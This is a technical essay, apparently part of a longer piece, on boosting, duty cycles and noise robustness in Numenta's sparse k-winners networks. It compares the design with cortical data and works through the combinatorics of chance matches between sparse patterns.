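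They compared learning with and without boosting in a system that predicted the number of taxi passengers in New York from a continuous stream of half-hourly counts. The system predicted best when the spatial pooler used both learning and boosting. With learning alone, it did about as well as with a randomly connected spatial pooler that did not learn. Without boosting, a large fraction of the units went unused. Yuwei reports that this was about half the units on the same taxi data, and that the older boosting rule gave almost the same result as no boosting.

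Layer entropy falls only slightly when many units go unused. Suppose the activation density is 2%, half the units in a layer never win, and the other half each win on 4% of inputs. Layer entropy is then 0.121 bits per unit, or 86% of the maximum of 0.141. An entropy around 90% of the maximum therefore doesn't prove that all units are in use. A count of the units that never win is more informative.

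High entropy also doesn't guarantee that a layer is useful. Cui and colleagues point out that choosing the winners at random would give high entropy, but the same input would then produce a different output each time. They therefore recommend measuring stability and noise robustness alongside entropy.

The taxi results are good evidence that boosting helps a Hebbian learner, but they may not apply to a network trained by backpropagation with a β about a hundredth as large. Ahmad and Scheinkman used boosting in all their sparse networks, so their results can't separate the effect of boosting from that of sparsity.

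### What the paper leaves out

In a forum thread about Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper, readers trying to rebuild the boosting rule noted that the paper gives neither α nor the starting value of the duty cycles. One reader simulated a single unit and suggested an α between 0.005 and 0.01, but later found that the best value also depends on the batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each update.

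The starting duty cycle doesn't matter as long as it is the same for all units. It fades at the same rate for each of them, so it never affects the differences between them, which alone determine the ranking. One reader started the duty cycles at k/n, which leads to the same winners as starting them at zero, as Numenta's code does according to a reply in another thread about Ahmad and Scheinkman.

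The value of α does matter, and Numenta's code offers a likely answer. For a batch of B inputs, the code calculates

d ← (d·(T − B) + wins)/T

where "wins" is the number of inputs in the batch for which the unit won, and T is 1,000 by default. Forum members describe this as a rolling average and as a different rule from the one in the paper. But the code doesn't store the last 1,000 results. The formula can be rewritten as

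d ← (1 − B/T)·d + (B/T)·(wins/B)

This is the paper's rule with α = B/T, applied to the share of wins in a whole batch. For single inputs, the default setting gives α = 0.001. According to the forum reply, this library contains the code used for the paper, so 0.001 per input is a reasonable guess for anyone repeating the experiments, unless the original settings overrode the default.

The code does depart from the paper's rule during the first 1,000 inputs, when T is the number of inputs seen so far. The duty cycle is then a plain average of all results to date, which are few at first. The reader who ran the simulation found that this makes early duty cycles erratic, giving some units an advantage even though all units win at the same rate. For example, after a first batch of four inputs, a unit that wins 10% of the time has a 66% chance of a duty cycle of 0 and a 29% chance of 0.25. At β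 = 1.5, the boosts for these two values differ by a factor of 1.45. To fix this, the reader used the paper's rule with a fixed α for the first 1,000 inputs and then switched to the code's version.

Ahmad and Scheinkman trained their sparse networks in batches of about four examples for the first epoch, so that the duty cycles could update often and settle. The code applies the same boosts to every input in a batch and updates the duty cycles only afterwards. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, batches of four give 15,000 updates in that epoch. With larger batches, a few units could dominate for longer before the boosts changed. Batches of more than 1,000 would break the code's default formula, because T − B would be negative.

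Numenta's code can also weaken boosting as training goes on. It includes a function, typically called once per epoch, that multiplies β by a fixed factor, 0.9 by default. Starting from 1.5, β would fall to 0.52 after ten epochs and 0.18 after twenty. The largest possible ratio between two boosts would drop from 4.5 to 1.7 and then 1.2. The paper mentions only the values 1.0 and 1.5, so someone who follows it alone might keep boosting at full strength throughout. In the TensorFlow version, the default factor for fully connected layers is 1, which leaves β unchanged.

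Boosting stays on after training. In the PyTorch code, the duty cycles stop changing, but the layer still uses them to pick winners, so each unit has a fixed advantage or handicap based on how often it won during training. If noise makes some units win far more often in a test, their boosts do not change.

### Other ways to share out the wins

*Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (DeSieno, 1988) had already addressed this problem in networks where only the unit whose weights are closest to the input wins. The method keeps a running record of each unit's share of wins. It handicaps units that win more than their fair share and gives a bonus to those that win less. It adds the bonus to the score instead of multiplying the score by it, so the bonus helps a weak unit even when its score is negative. As in boosting, though, the correction is proportional to the imbalance and disappears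 with it.

Földiák (1990), in *Forming Sparse Representations by Local Anti-Hebbian Learning*, gave each unit an adjustable threshold. The threshold rises a little whenever the unit is active and falls a little whenever it is not, in amounts that cancel out when the unit is active at the target rate. An idle unit's threshold keeps falling until the unit becomes active, however weak its response was at the start. Boosting has a maximum strength, whereas this method eventually activates any unit that is at all sensitive to the input. As a result, a unit tuned to a rare feature may start responding to other things as well.

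e2eml.school's *k-sparse layer for neural networks* describes a method based on waiting time. Each unit has a sensitivity, and every time the layer passes the unit over, its sensitivity moves 1% of the remaining distance towards a maximum of 10. After 100 losses in a row, it has covered about 63% of the distance. The author chose both numbers by trial and error.

The lifetime sparsity rule in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* keeps each unit's strongest responses within a batch. Units don't compete with each other, so a unit with small weights is at no disadvantage. Every unit gets the same number of wins in every batch, while boosting can only bring the units close to equal use. However, the rule has to rank responses across a batch, so it can't pick winners for a single input after training. In a forum thread on Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper, one commenter objected that they had not shown boosting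 to be any better than this earlier method.

The same problem arises in large language models that use a mixture of experts, but with small networks in place of single units. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many of these networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to the few experts with the highest scores. Without correction, the router may send too many tokens to a few experts, which then learn more and receive still more tokens. This also wastes hardware, because experts often run on different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

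A common remedy is to penalize uneven use in the loss function, but a strong penalty can interfere with what the model should learn. Opinions differ on whether adding a loss term or altering the units' activity is better for sparse networks in general. A commenter in *Deep neural networks need boosting* chose to enforce sparsity with an extra loss term because altering the units' activity had made the network perform worse.

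The AI company DeepSeek took an approach closer to boosting in its V3 model of December 2024. In each of the model's mixture-of-experts layers, a router chooses eight of 256 experts for each token. The router adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing, but uses the original scores to weight the chosen experts' outputs. Similarly, boosting in the k-winners layer affects which units win but not the values they output.

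The bias itself works more like Földiák's thresholds. After each training step, DeepSeek's method adjusts each expert's bias by a small fixed amount, down if the expert is overloaded and up if it is underloaded. These corrections add up for as long as the imbalance lasts, with no ceiling like e^β. DeepSeek stopped adjusting the biases for the last part of training, and it kept a very small penalty in the loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, adopted the bias method for its GLM-4.5 model in 2025.

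## How closely does the design follow the cortex?

Ahmad and Scheinkman open their paper by contrasting most artificial networks, which rely on dense representations, with biological networks, which rely on sparse ones. Every part of their design has some counterpart in the neocortex, but some counterparts are much closer than others.

### How many neurons are active

Neuroscientists long overestimated how active the cortex is because they used to push a metal electrode through the tissue until it detected a vigorously firing neuron. Hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the electrode's tip, close enough to detect. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* points out that researchers would not have had to search for an active neuron if most were active. Some have suggested that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent.

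Later methods reduce this bias. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador attached a glass electrode to one cell at a time in awake rats, which works whether or not the cell is firing (*Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, 2008). At any instant, fewer than 5% of the neurons were firing at a high rate in response to a sound. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* used a laser microscope to watch many neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake monkeys. Only 0.5% responded to a given natural image at half their maximum strength or more.

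In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) separately estimated from energy use that possibly fewer than 1% of neurons in the human cortex can be strongly active at the same time. He calculated the energy needed for a single spike, the electrical pulse a neuron sends, and compared it with the energy the cortex consumes.

Other figures are much higher, including two that *Balanced Active Core in Heterogeneous Neuronal Networks* cites, for smell and for touch:

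| System | Share active | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey visual cortex | 0.5% | Neurons at half their maximum response or more, for one image |
| Rat auditory cortex | Under 5% | Neurons firing at a high rate at any instant |
| Olfactory cortex | About 10% | Neurons that respond to one odour |
| Mouse whisker cortex | About 50% | Neurons that fire at all during a task |
| Spatial pooler | 2% | Winners for one input |
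| Speech network, last hidden layer | 10% in training, 15% in use | Winners for one input |

Much of the spread arises because researchers counted different things. A neuron that fires once during a task counts towards the 50%, but it may be silent for nearly all of the task. Activation density is most comparable to the monkey figure, which is also based on strong responses to a single input. At that density, a layer of 1,000 units would have 5 winners instead of the speech network's 100. The spatial pooler's 2% is within the range for the cortex, but most layers in the 2019 networks are considerably denser.

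### How neurons connect

The cortex's equivalent of weight density depends on which neurons count as possible partners. Song and colleagues (2005), in *Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, recorded from groups of four nearby neurons in rat visual cortex and found that about 12% of the possible connections existed. This is close to the 10% weight density of Ahmad and Scheinkman's sparsest speech network, although they measured connections within a layer and the network's weights link one layer to the next. The share is much smaller in a larger population. A neuron with 6,000 synapses, or points of contact with other neurons, can connect to at most 3% of 200,000 cells.

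The design differs from the cortex more in the pattern of its connections than in their number. In the speech network's last hidden layer, each unit has exactly 640 incoming connections. Because the wiring is random, nearly all of the layer's 1,600 inputs have between 350 and 450 outgoing connections. In *Physical Network Constraints Define the Lognormal Architecture of the Brain's Connectome*, Piazza, Barabási and colleagues (2025) compared eight experimentally mapped wiring diagrams of nervous systems and found that random networks describe them badly. The number of connections per neuron is roughly log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), so most neurons have relatively few connections and a small minority have very many. Song and colleagues also found tightly connected groups of three neurons more often than expected by chance.

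The k-winners units are simpler than neurons because each computes a single weighted sum of its inputs. In *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2016), Hawkins and Ahmad had already criticised artificial networks for treating neurons this way. In a real neuron, 8 to 20 synapses close together on a dendrite, one of the branches that receive input, can trigger a local spike when they are active at the same time. Hawkins and Ahmad estimated that a neuron could use these spikes to recognise about 300 separate patterns, most of which would only prepare it to fire sooner.

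### How neurons compete

In cortical circuits, excitatory neurons can activate inhibitory ones, which reduce the activity of excitatory neurons around them. No step ranks all the neurons. *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits* (Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that such a circuit can pick out arbitrarily small differences between its inputs. The paper's model follows Dale's law, under which a neuron's outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. By contrast, a unit in the Numenta networks can have outgoing weights of both signs.

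Competition in the spatial pooler can be local, with each unit competing only with its neighbours. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how wide an area of the input the units cover. A unit also needs a minimum amount of input to become active, so a weak input can produce fewer winners than usual. In a fully connected k-winners layer, all units compete with each other and there is no minimum input.

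Cui and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping the number of winners fixed. If it varied, a neuron that fires when enough of its inputs are active would respond too easily to patterns with many active cells and miss patterns with few. But recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, show no fixed number. *The log-dynamic brain* (Buzsáki and Mizuseki, 2014) reviews recordings of brief bursts in which many neurons there fire together. The share of neurons taking part follows a log-normal distribution, with many small and medium bursts and occasional very large ones. In two examples, 7 and 12 of the 75 recorded cells fired. The hippocampus isn't part of the neocortex, so this is only indirect evidence against a fixed k in the neocortex.

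### How neurons regulate their activity

The biological counterpart of boosting is homeostatic plasticity, the set of processes by which neurons keep their activity within a working range. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* reviews an experiment in which researchers recorded continuously from the visual cortex of young rats before and after depriving it of input by closing one eye. Firing rates fell and then recovered, even though the eye stayed closed. Hengen, Torrado Pacheco and colleagues (2016) found that individual neurons returned to their own precise firing rates, called set points, while the rats were awake and active but not while they slept. *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis* reports that neurons can also lower their rates towards individual set points after a rise.

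Boosting changes how easily a unit wins without changing its weights, so its closest match in the cortex is a neuron's control of its own excitability. In mice, the gene *Rem2* contributes to this control. *Rem2 stabilizes intrinsic excitability and spontaneous firing in visual circuits* reports recordings in brain slices from scattered visual cortex neurons that had the gene deleted. These neurons fired spontaneously at 0.52 spikes per second on average, compared with 0.15 in neurons that still had the gene.

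However, a more excitable neuron sends out more spikes, while a boost changes which units win but not their output. The timescales may also differ. Synaptic scaling, in which a neuron adjusts the strength of its synapses to stabilise its firing, takes hours to days in rodents, according to *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*. Numenta's duty cycles cover about 1,000 inputs by default, which would take less than six minutes at three images a second, roughly the rate at which people move their eyes to a new point.

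Boosting also differs from the cortex in applying the same rule to every unit. In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) followed individual neurons in adult mice after removing an eye. Only a fraction of the excitatory neurons regained their activity, and the inhibitory neurons did not recover.

### Equal use and unequal firing

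The most serious mismatch is that boosting pushes every unit towards the same duty cycle, k/n, whereas neurons return to individual set points that differ widely. Buzsáki and Mizuseki report that the average firing rates of cortical neurons span at least four orders of magnitude and are typically log-normal. If four orders of magnitude cover nearly all neurons (three standard deviations on either side of the mean of the log rates), the busiest 10% produce about 60% of all spikes, compared with 10% if all neurons fired equally.

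Buzsáki and Mizuseki suggest that this inequality is useful because a minority of neurons can handle most situations, while complete accuracy requires a very large share of the network. Cui and colleagues based boosting on the opposite idea, that units that are active very often or very rarely waste capacity.

Buzsáki and Mizuseki acknowledge that the skew could partly come from the recording methods. Metal electrodes favour fast-firing neurons, and mixing slow excitatory cells with faster inhibitory ones can be enough to make a recording look skewed. But the pattern also appears in long recordings with probes that monitor many cells and let researchers separate the two types. The exact shape of the distribution is less certain. In *Sleep Promotes, and Sleep Loss Inhibits, Selective Changes in Firing Rate*, rates in the visual cortex were closer to log-normal than to a bell curve, but three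 of the four groups of animals deviated significantly from log-normal.

One possible defense of boosting is that unequal firing is a by-product of how neurons work, with no function of its own. *A Markov model for the temporal dynamics of balanced random networks* cites a theoretical study in which log-normal firing rates arose in a randomly connected model network. If the skew has no function, an engineer loses nothing by removing it.

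The other reply is that firing rate and duty cycle measure different things. A neuron's average rate depends on how often it responds and how strongly, while a unit's duty cycle depends only on how often it wins. Two k-winners units can therefore have the same duty cycle and very different average outputs. *Logarithmic distributions prove that intrinsic learning is Hebbian* provides some support for this reading, because slow neurons in the data it covers never reached the rates of fast ones, even when fully activated. But response strength can't explain all of the inequality, because half the neurons in the auditory cortex recordings did not respond to any of the simple sounds. At least for those sounds, neurons also differed in how often they responded.

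The objection applies most clearly to the spatial pooler, which came close to using its units equally. Boosting in the 2019 networks is much weaker and leaves considerable inequality, so those networks may resemble the cortex more in this respect than Ahmad and Scheinkman intended.

### Learning and rewiring

Hawkins and Ahmad had listed local learning rules among the requirements for a model of the neocortex. Each neuron should learn from information available to it at the time, without a global objective. Backpropagation does not meet this requirement, because it adjusts all the weights to reduce a single loss.

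The spatial pooler's Hebbian rule is local, and it also changes which connections exist. Each potential connection has a value between 0 and 1, called its permanence, which rises in steps of 0.1 and falls in steps of 0.02. The connection exists only while its permanence is above 0.5, so connections appear and disappear with experience, as synapses do in the cortex. The 2019 networks have a fixed set of connections.

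Cui and colleagues tested how well rewiring compensates for damage. They trained a spatial pooler of 1,024 units on images of bars, then simulated a stroke by removing 121 units that covered the centre of the image. Units near the gap formed new connections to the centre and partly restored its coverage. A unit with a fixed mask could only change the strength of its existing connections.

When Cui and colleagues switched the spatial pooler to a completely new set of inputs, it adapted quickly but forgot the old set, because boosting reassigned all the units to the new one. Such forgetting would be a serious problem for an animal.

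### Does the brain rely on sparse coding?

The comparison so far assumes that sparse activity is central to how the brain represents things. Spanne and Jörntell (2015) dispute this in *Questioning the Role of Sparse Coding in the Brain*. They argue that sparse codes are worse at generalising, because if two similar situations activate different neurons, what an animal learns in one won't carry over to the other. They also question how researchers measure sparseness and how strong the experimental support is. In their view, inhibitory neurons and silent synapses (connections that have no effect until learning activates them) could provide the fast learning and large memory usually credited to sparse coding.

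A sparse code can preserve the similarity between inputs, though. Cui and colleagues merged pairs of images of crosses and compared the winners for the merged image with those for the originals. The average overlap was about 42, against about 6.5 for two random images. This result comes from one model and doesn't show that the brain preserves similarity well enough to generalise.

The monkey recordings remove some of the doubt about the evidence because they measured sparseness directly across a large population of neurons. The few active neurons also carried enough information for a decoding program to distinguish complex patterns in natural scenes. But the recordings cover only the upper layers of one visual area, and the program's success does not prove that the rest of the brain uses the signals in the same way. There is good evidence for sparse activity in parts of the sensory cortex,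 but much less that sparse coding is a general principle of the brain.

### What the likeness can lend to an engineering claim

Even if the whole cortex were sparse, the reason might have nothing to do with noise. Lennie's explanation is that spikes use a lot of energy. Activity in an artificial network doesn't use energy in the same way, and sparse activity did not make the 2019 networks faster.

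The spatial pooler also shows that sparse activity alone does not make a network robust. Cui and colleagues scored how well its set of winners held up under noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.25 before learning to 0.65 after, while the share of active units stayed at about 2%. They credit the improvement to the Hebbian rule, which the 2019 design replaced with gradient descent. The spatial pooler's robustness is therefore weak evidence that the k-winners networks are robust.

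Biology is more useful as a source of ideas to test than as evidence that they will work. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, compared versions of a small network with and without seven such mechanisms to see whether they help with grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. The study used two small, artificial tasks and tested generalisation, not resistance to noise. Homeostasis helped most consistently, followed by removing connections. Lateral inhibition, the counterpart of selecting winners, was among the mechanisms with smaller or less consistent effects. All seven mechanisms came from biology, so knowing their origin was not enough to predict which ones would help.

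## Why should sparse representations resist noise?

Ahmad and Scheinkman explain noise resistance with a counting argument that Ahmad and Jeff Hawkins developed in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (2016). Ahmad and Hawkins asked how a few synapses on a dendrite could reliably recognise one pattern of activity among thousands of cells. They argued that two unrelated sparse patterns share very few active cells, so a detector can accept a badly damaged copy of its own pattern with little risk of responding to a different one.

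### Counting chance matches

The argument uses binary vectors, which are lists of ones and zeros, here of length n. The ones, or active bits, stand for active units. The overlap of two vectors is the number of positions where both have a one, and the vectors match if their overlap is at least a threshold θ.

Take a stored vector with w active bits and compare it with a vector that has a active bits in random positions. The probability of a chance match is

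P(overlap ≥ θ) = Σ C(w, b) · C(n − w, a − b) / C(n, a), summed over b from θ to w

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. The term C(w, b) counts the ways to choose b shared bits, and C(n − w, a − b) counts the ways to place the other bits where the stored vector has zeros. The denominator counts all vectors with a active bits. Statisticians know this as the hypergeometric distribution.

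Suppose both vectors have 4 active bits and θ = 3. With n = 20, 4 × 16 = 64 vectors share exactly three active bits with the stored vector, and one shares all four. So 65 of the 4,845 possible vectors match, a probability of 0.0134. This probability falls to 0.0016 at n = 40 and 0.0002 at n = 80. But if half the bits of the comparison vector are active, the probability stays near 0.3 at all three lengths, because each of the stored vector's four active bits has about an even chance of also being active in the comparison vector.

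### What tolerance costs

A lower threshold lets a detector tolerate more damage but makes chance matches more likely. In Ahmad and Scheinkman's main example, the stored vector has 24 active bits and θ is 12, so the detector still recognises its pattern after half the active bits have disappeared. By the formula, a random vector with 24 active bits has a chance match probability of about 10⁻¹¹ at n = 500 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ at n = 1,000. If half the random vector's bits are active, the probability is about 58% at either length.

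Ahmad and Hawkins also calculated the risk that a detector misses its own pattern. In their example, 300 cells are active in a population of 10,000, and a dendrite with a threshold of 12 has synapses to 30 of them. If 60 of the 300 cells become inactive, the dendrite has a less than one in ten million chance of missing the pattern. They put the probability of a chance match at about 10⁻¹².

*Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* uses the same formula to calculate how much extra tolerance raises the chance of a false match. With 1% of 200,000 cells active, a dendrite that needs all 10 of its synapses to be active has a chance match probability of 9.8 × 10⁻²¹. With 20 synapses and the same threshold, the dendrite can still detect its pattern when half of it is missing, and the paper gives a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The paper's figures for the 30-synapse and 20-synapse dendrites are too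 low. The formula gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which are still negligible.

The risk of a false match stays small when many detectors work at once. With M detectors, the probability that at least one matches by chance is at most M times the probability for one. By this bound, a million dendrites with 30 synapses each and a threshold of 15 would produce a false match for about one random pattern in a billion. One dendrite can also store several patterns. Ahmad and Hawkins calculated that a dendrite with 25 synapses for each of ten patterns would match a random pattern less than once in 10¹¹ times, with 100 of 20,000 cells active and a threshold of 15.

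### How fast the risk falls

Both papers describe the decline in chance matches as exponential in n, or even faster. Neither derives a rate, and the formula gives a slower one when the number of active bits is fixed. If w, a and θ stay the same while n grows, the probability approaches

P ≈ C(w, θ) · a(a − 1)…(a − θ + 1) / n^θ

This is a power law, so doubling n divides the probability by about 2^θ, which is 8 for θ = 3 and 4,096 for θ = 12. In the example with 4 active bits, the probability falls 8.5-fold from n = 20 to n = 40 and 8.2-fold from n = 40 to n = 80. If the decline were exponential, the same 8.5-fold drop would be followed by a 72-fold one. At θ = 12 the power law is so steep that it can look exponential on a chart.

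For a truly exponential decline, the number of active bits and θ must grow in proportion to n. The table compares four cases, the first three of which start from the same example:

| n | 4 active bits in both vectors, θ = 3 | 20% of bits active in both, θ = 75% of active bits | 4 stored bits, θ = 3, other vector 20% active | 4 stored bits, θ = 3, other vector half active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0134 | 0.0134 | 0.0134 | 0.29 |
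| 40 | 0.0016 | 0.00018 | 0.0204 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.0002 | 0.00000004 | 0.0238 | 0.31 |

When only the length and the number of active bits in the other vector grow, in proportion to each other, the probability rises slightly and then levels off. Each stored bit keeps the same chance of meeting an active one. Ahmad and Hawkins report a faster-than-exponential drop in a chart they describe as holding the share of active cells and the number of synapses fixed, but their formula gives no drop under those conditions. For the probability to drop that way, the number of active cells, rather than their share, would have to stay fixed.

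Widening a layer therefore doesn't always help. If its activation density stays the same, the units that receive its output also need more connections and a higher threshold to benefit from the extra width.

### From bits to real numbers

Units in the 2019 networks output real numbers, so a match depends on the size of those numbers as well as the overlap. Ahmad and Hawkins had argued that finer-grained values could only add to what binary vectors can do. Ahmad and Scheinkman's simulations show that whether they do depends on scale.

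The simulation used random weight vectors with 32 non-zero entries between −1/32 and 1/32. The inputs were also random, with non-zero entries drawn between 0 and 2/32 and then multiplied by a scale factor S. The threshold was half the average dot product of a weight vector with itself, or 1/192. At S = 1, chance matches became rarer as n grew, much as they do for binary vectors. With n fixed at 1,000, chance matches became far more common as S increased.

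This is because the product of a weight and an input is at most S/512. Reaching the threshold for a match therefore takes at least three shared entries at S = 1, but a single shared entry can be enough at S = 3.

Selecting winners removes part of this problem, because the cutoff moves with the input. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, note that multiplying the whole input by a positive constant leaves the winners unchanged, though this is true only if the units have no biases. This property doesn't help when noise makes some inputs much larger and leaves others unchanged, as the white pixels in the MNIST test do.

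### Patterns that are not random

The formula assumes that every possible pattern is equally likely. Ahmad and Scheinkman acknowledge that error rates are higher when some patterns are more common than others. In their example, a network that mostly receives ten inputs could not have an error rate much below 10%. This is why they want all units to have equal duty cycles.

Equal duty cycles reduce the average overlap. For two independent inputs, a unit with duty cycle d wins both times with probability d², so the average overlap is the sum of d² over all units. In a layer of 1,000 units with 100 winners, the average is 10 if all units win equally often, but 20 if half the units never win and the rest share the wins equally.

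But equal duty cycles don't make patterns random. Suppose the 1,000 units form ten fixed groups of 100, and the units in a group always win together. If each group wins for a tenth of the inputs, every duty cycle is on target, layer entropy is at its maximum, and the average overlap is still 10. Yet the layer can produce only ten patterns, so two unrelated inputs have a 10% chance of producing the same one. If the winners were random, the probability of two patterns sharing at least 50 of their 100 units would be about 10⁻²⁸. Boosting can't prevent this because it tracks only how often each unit wins, not which units win together.

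Ahmad and Hawkins acknowledge that they assume random, uncorrelated activity. They cite recordings in which cortical neurons were only weakly correlated, argue that sparse patterns can tolerate considerable overlap, and leave other distributions to future research. Correlation matters more for the 2019 networks because images and speech are highly structured. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, studied a small input layer that feeds a larger, sparsely active one. They found that the small number of input dimensions creates extra overlap between the patterns for different stimuli, which limits the benefit of adding units.

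### How sparse the tested layers are

The theory works best at densities like the spatial pooler's 2%. The sparse networks that Ahmad and Scheinkman tested are much denser, with 6.7% to 33% of the 150 to 1,500 units in their last hidden layers active during training.

The higher density of the larger layers is not an obstacle, because the probability of sharing half of 100 winners is about 10⁻²⁸ in a layer of 1,000 units with 10% active.

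The smallest MNIST network, however, has only 150 hidden units. With 50 winners, two random sets share at least half their units about once in 460 cases. With the 75 winners used after training, that probability is exactly 50%. According to the theory, that layer should have almost no protection from confusion. Yet the network coped much better with noise than its dense counterpart, so something other than the rarity of chance matches must have helped.

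The connections are also much denser than in the theory. A dendrite in Ahmad and Hawkins has 30 synapses for 10,000 cells, or 0.3%. In the speech network's last hidden layer, each unit connects to 40% of its inputs, so a random pattern of 200 active inputs overlaps with the unit's connections in about 80 places, with a typical deviation of 6 or 7. Overlap alone therefore does little to distinguish one pattern from another. Distinguishing them depends on the sizes and signs of the unit's weights, which the counting argument leaves out.

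### Whether the same units still win

The formula shows how many missing bits a detector can tolerate, but not how many go missing when noise enters the network. A noisy image can still have different winners from the clean one, even when the risk of confusion with unrelated patterns is low. *Avoiding Catastrophe*, a later paper on networks modelled on dendrites, cites both Numenta papers for the claim that slight changes to the input are less likely to disrupt a trained pattern recogniser. It also lists low overlap between separate things as an advantage of sparsity, but low overlap alone can't establish the claim about noise.

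No loser can overtake a winner if noise moves each pre-activation by at most half the gap between the k-th largest pre-activation and the next one. In the six-unit example, that gap was 0.1, so each pre-activation can move by up to 0.05. With boosting, the same rule applies to the boosted values.

Independent noise with standard deviation σ in every input typically moves a unit's pre-activation by σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of its weight vector. *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) has a similar product of weight length and noise in its stability condition for classifiers that read sparse codes, and recommends keeping the weights small. Removing connections doesn't by itself shorten the weight vector. Numenta's initialisation compensates for missing connections, so ‖w‖ starts at about 0.58 whether a unit has 640 connections or 1,600. Any advantage from sparse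 weights would therefore have to come from training or from noise that affects inputs unequally.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units whose pre-activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the weakest winner and the strongest loser averages about 0.006 with 100 winners and about 0.02 with 20. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 then shifts every pre-activation, some winners will almost certainly change. Sparser layers lose a larger share of their winners despite the wider gap. The loss is about 3% if half the units are active, 7% if 10% are active and 10% if 2% are active.

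Babadi and Sompolinsky found the same effect in their more detailed model. When the connections to the larger layer have random weights, the layer amplifies noise in the input, and sparser activity makes this worse. Mao and Ryali, in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, a set of lecture slides on that work, explain that when fewer units are active, the units that noise switches on or off are more numerous relative to the active ones. Sparser activity also reduces the overlap between stimuli, so a classifier that reads the layer faces a trade-off between less overlap and less noise. Biologists have drawn a similar conclusion about the fruit fly's mushroom body, which stores memories of smells in sparse patterns. According to *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, responses in such layers vary more between repeated trials when fewer than 10% of the cells respond, and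 a moderately sparse code may be the best compromise.

### What learning can change

Babadi and Sompolinsky got the opposite result when the weights reflected the structure of the input. In their model, inputs form clusters, each made up of noisy versions of one stimulus. When the weights encode these clusters, very sparse activity reduces both the noise within a cluster and the excess overlap between clusters. Mao and Ryali point out that the learning rule requires the centre of every cluster, which is more detailed information than labels. They also argue that the margin separating the classes matters more than either quantity Babadi and Sompolinsky analysed.

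The 2019 networks fall between these two cases. Their connections are chosen at random, but gradient descent sets the weights to reduce classification errors, which could also make the winners more stable. The spatial pooler improved after learning even though its activation density did not change, which also suggests that the weights matter.

*Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) supports the view that sparsity can help once units have learnt to respond reliably. It analyses a network with a sparse middle layer of binary units, each of which separates the inputs that should activate it from the rest by a margin. Noise has little effect if it is small compared with this margin. With random noise in the input, networks with sparser middle layers kept their output errors close to zero over a larger range of noise levels. The result does not carry over directly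 to a k-winners layer, because these units do not compete for a fixed number of places.

*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) also assumes a margin in its analysis, a positive "encoder gap" that measures how far the features outside an input's sparse code are from entering it. The gap depends not only on the number of active features but also on how similar the features are and how well the code fits the input, so sparsity alone does not guarantee a large gap.

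### When a winner changes

Xiao and colleagues prove that as a k-winners layer with random weights gets wider, smaller changes to the input are enough to alter its set of winners. The matching argument, which favours wide layers, can still hold, because a detector that needs 50 of 100 winners to match can tolerate the loss of one.

When two units swap places, as B and C did in the six-unit example, the damage depends on how the next layer uses the winners. Xiao and colleagues show that the jump in output grows as the activation density falls. They want these jumps because an attacker can't use gradients to find a harmful change to the input when the function keeps jumping. Under random noise, however, the jumps could cause errors.

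Researchers have recently measured both the gap and the jumps in sparse autoencoders, which descend from the k-sparse autoencoder and represent a language model's internal activity with a small number of active features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined five pairs of autoencoders attached to successive layers of small language models. Setting one active feature in the earlier layer to zero changed which features won in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing it by a tenth changed the winners in 19% to 25% of cases.

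When setting a feature to zero changed the winners, the features that entered or left the set of winners accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the output. In a comparable pair of ReLU autoencoders, features crossing zero accounted for 5%. The comparison shows that selecting winners can amplify a small disturbance much more than ReLU would, although removing a single feature is different from adding random noise.

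In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used rewording as the disturbance. They gave the language model GPT-2 pairs of texts with the same meaning and checked which features stayed active. After the rewording, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

When Huang and colleagues raised the number of winners, k, from 32 to 128, the share of examples with a gap below 0.01 rose from 10% to 54%, and the probability that a rarely used feature stayed active fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Making the layer four times as wide had little effect on either. The bell-curve model also predicts that crowding at the cutoff depends mainly on k in very sparse layers. It doesn't predict the loss of rare features, which tend to lie closer to the cutoff than common ones.

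Boosting could make the gap smaller. In the earlier example of two units competing for one place, boosting reached a balance when their boosted values were equal, which leaves no gap. In a real layer, the pre-activations vary from input to input, so the gap doesn't disappear. But a rule that raises the values of rarely used units and lowers those of overused ones can still bring competing units closer together near the cutoff. Boosting may therefore make the winners less stable as it produces the even use of units that the matching argument requires.

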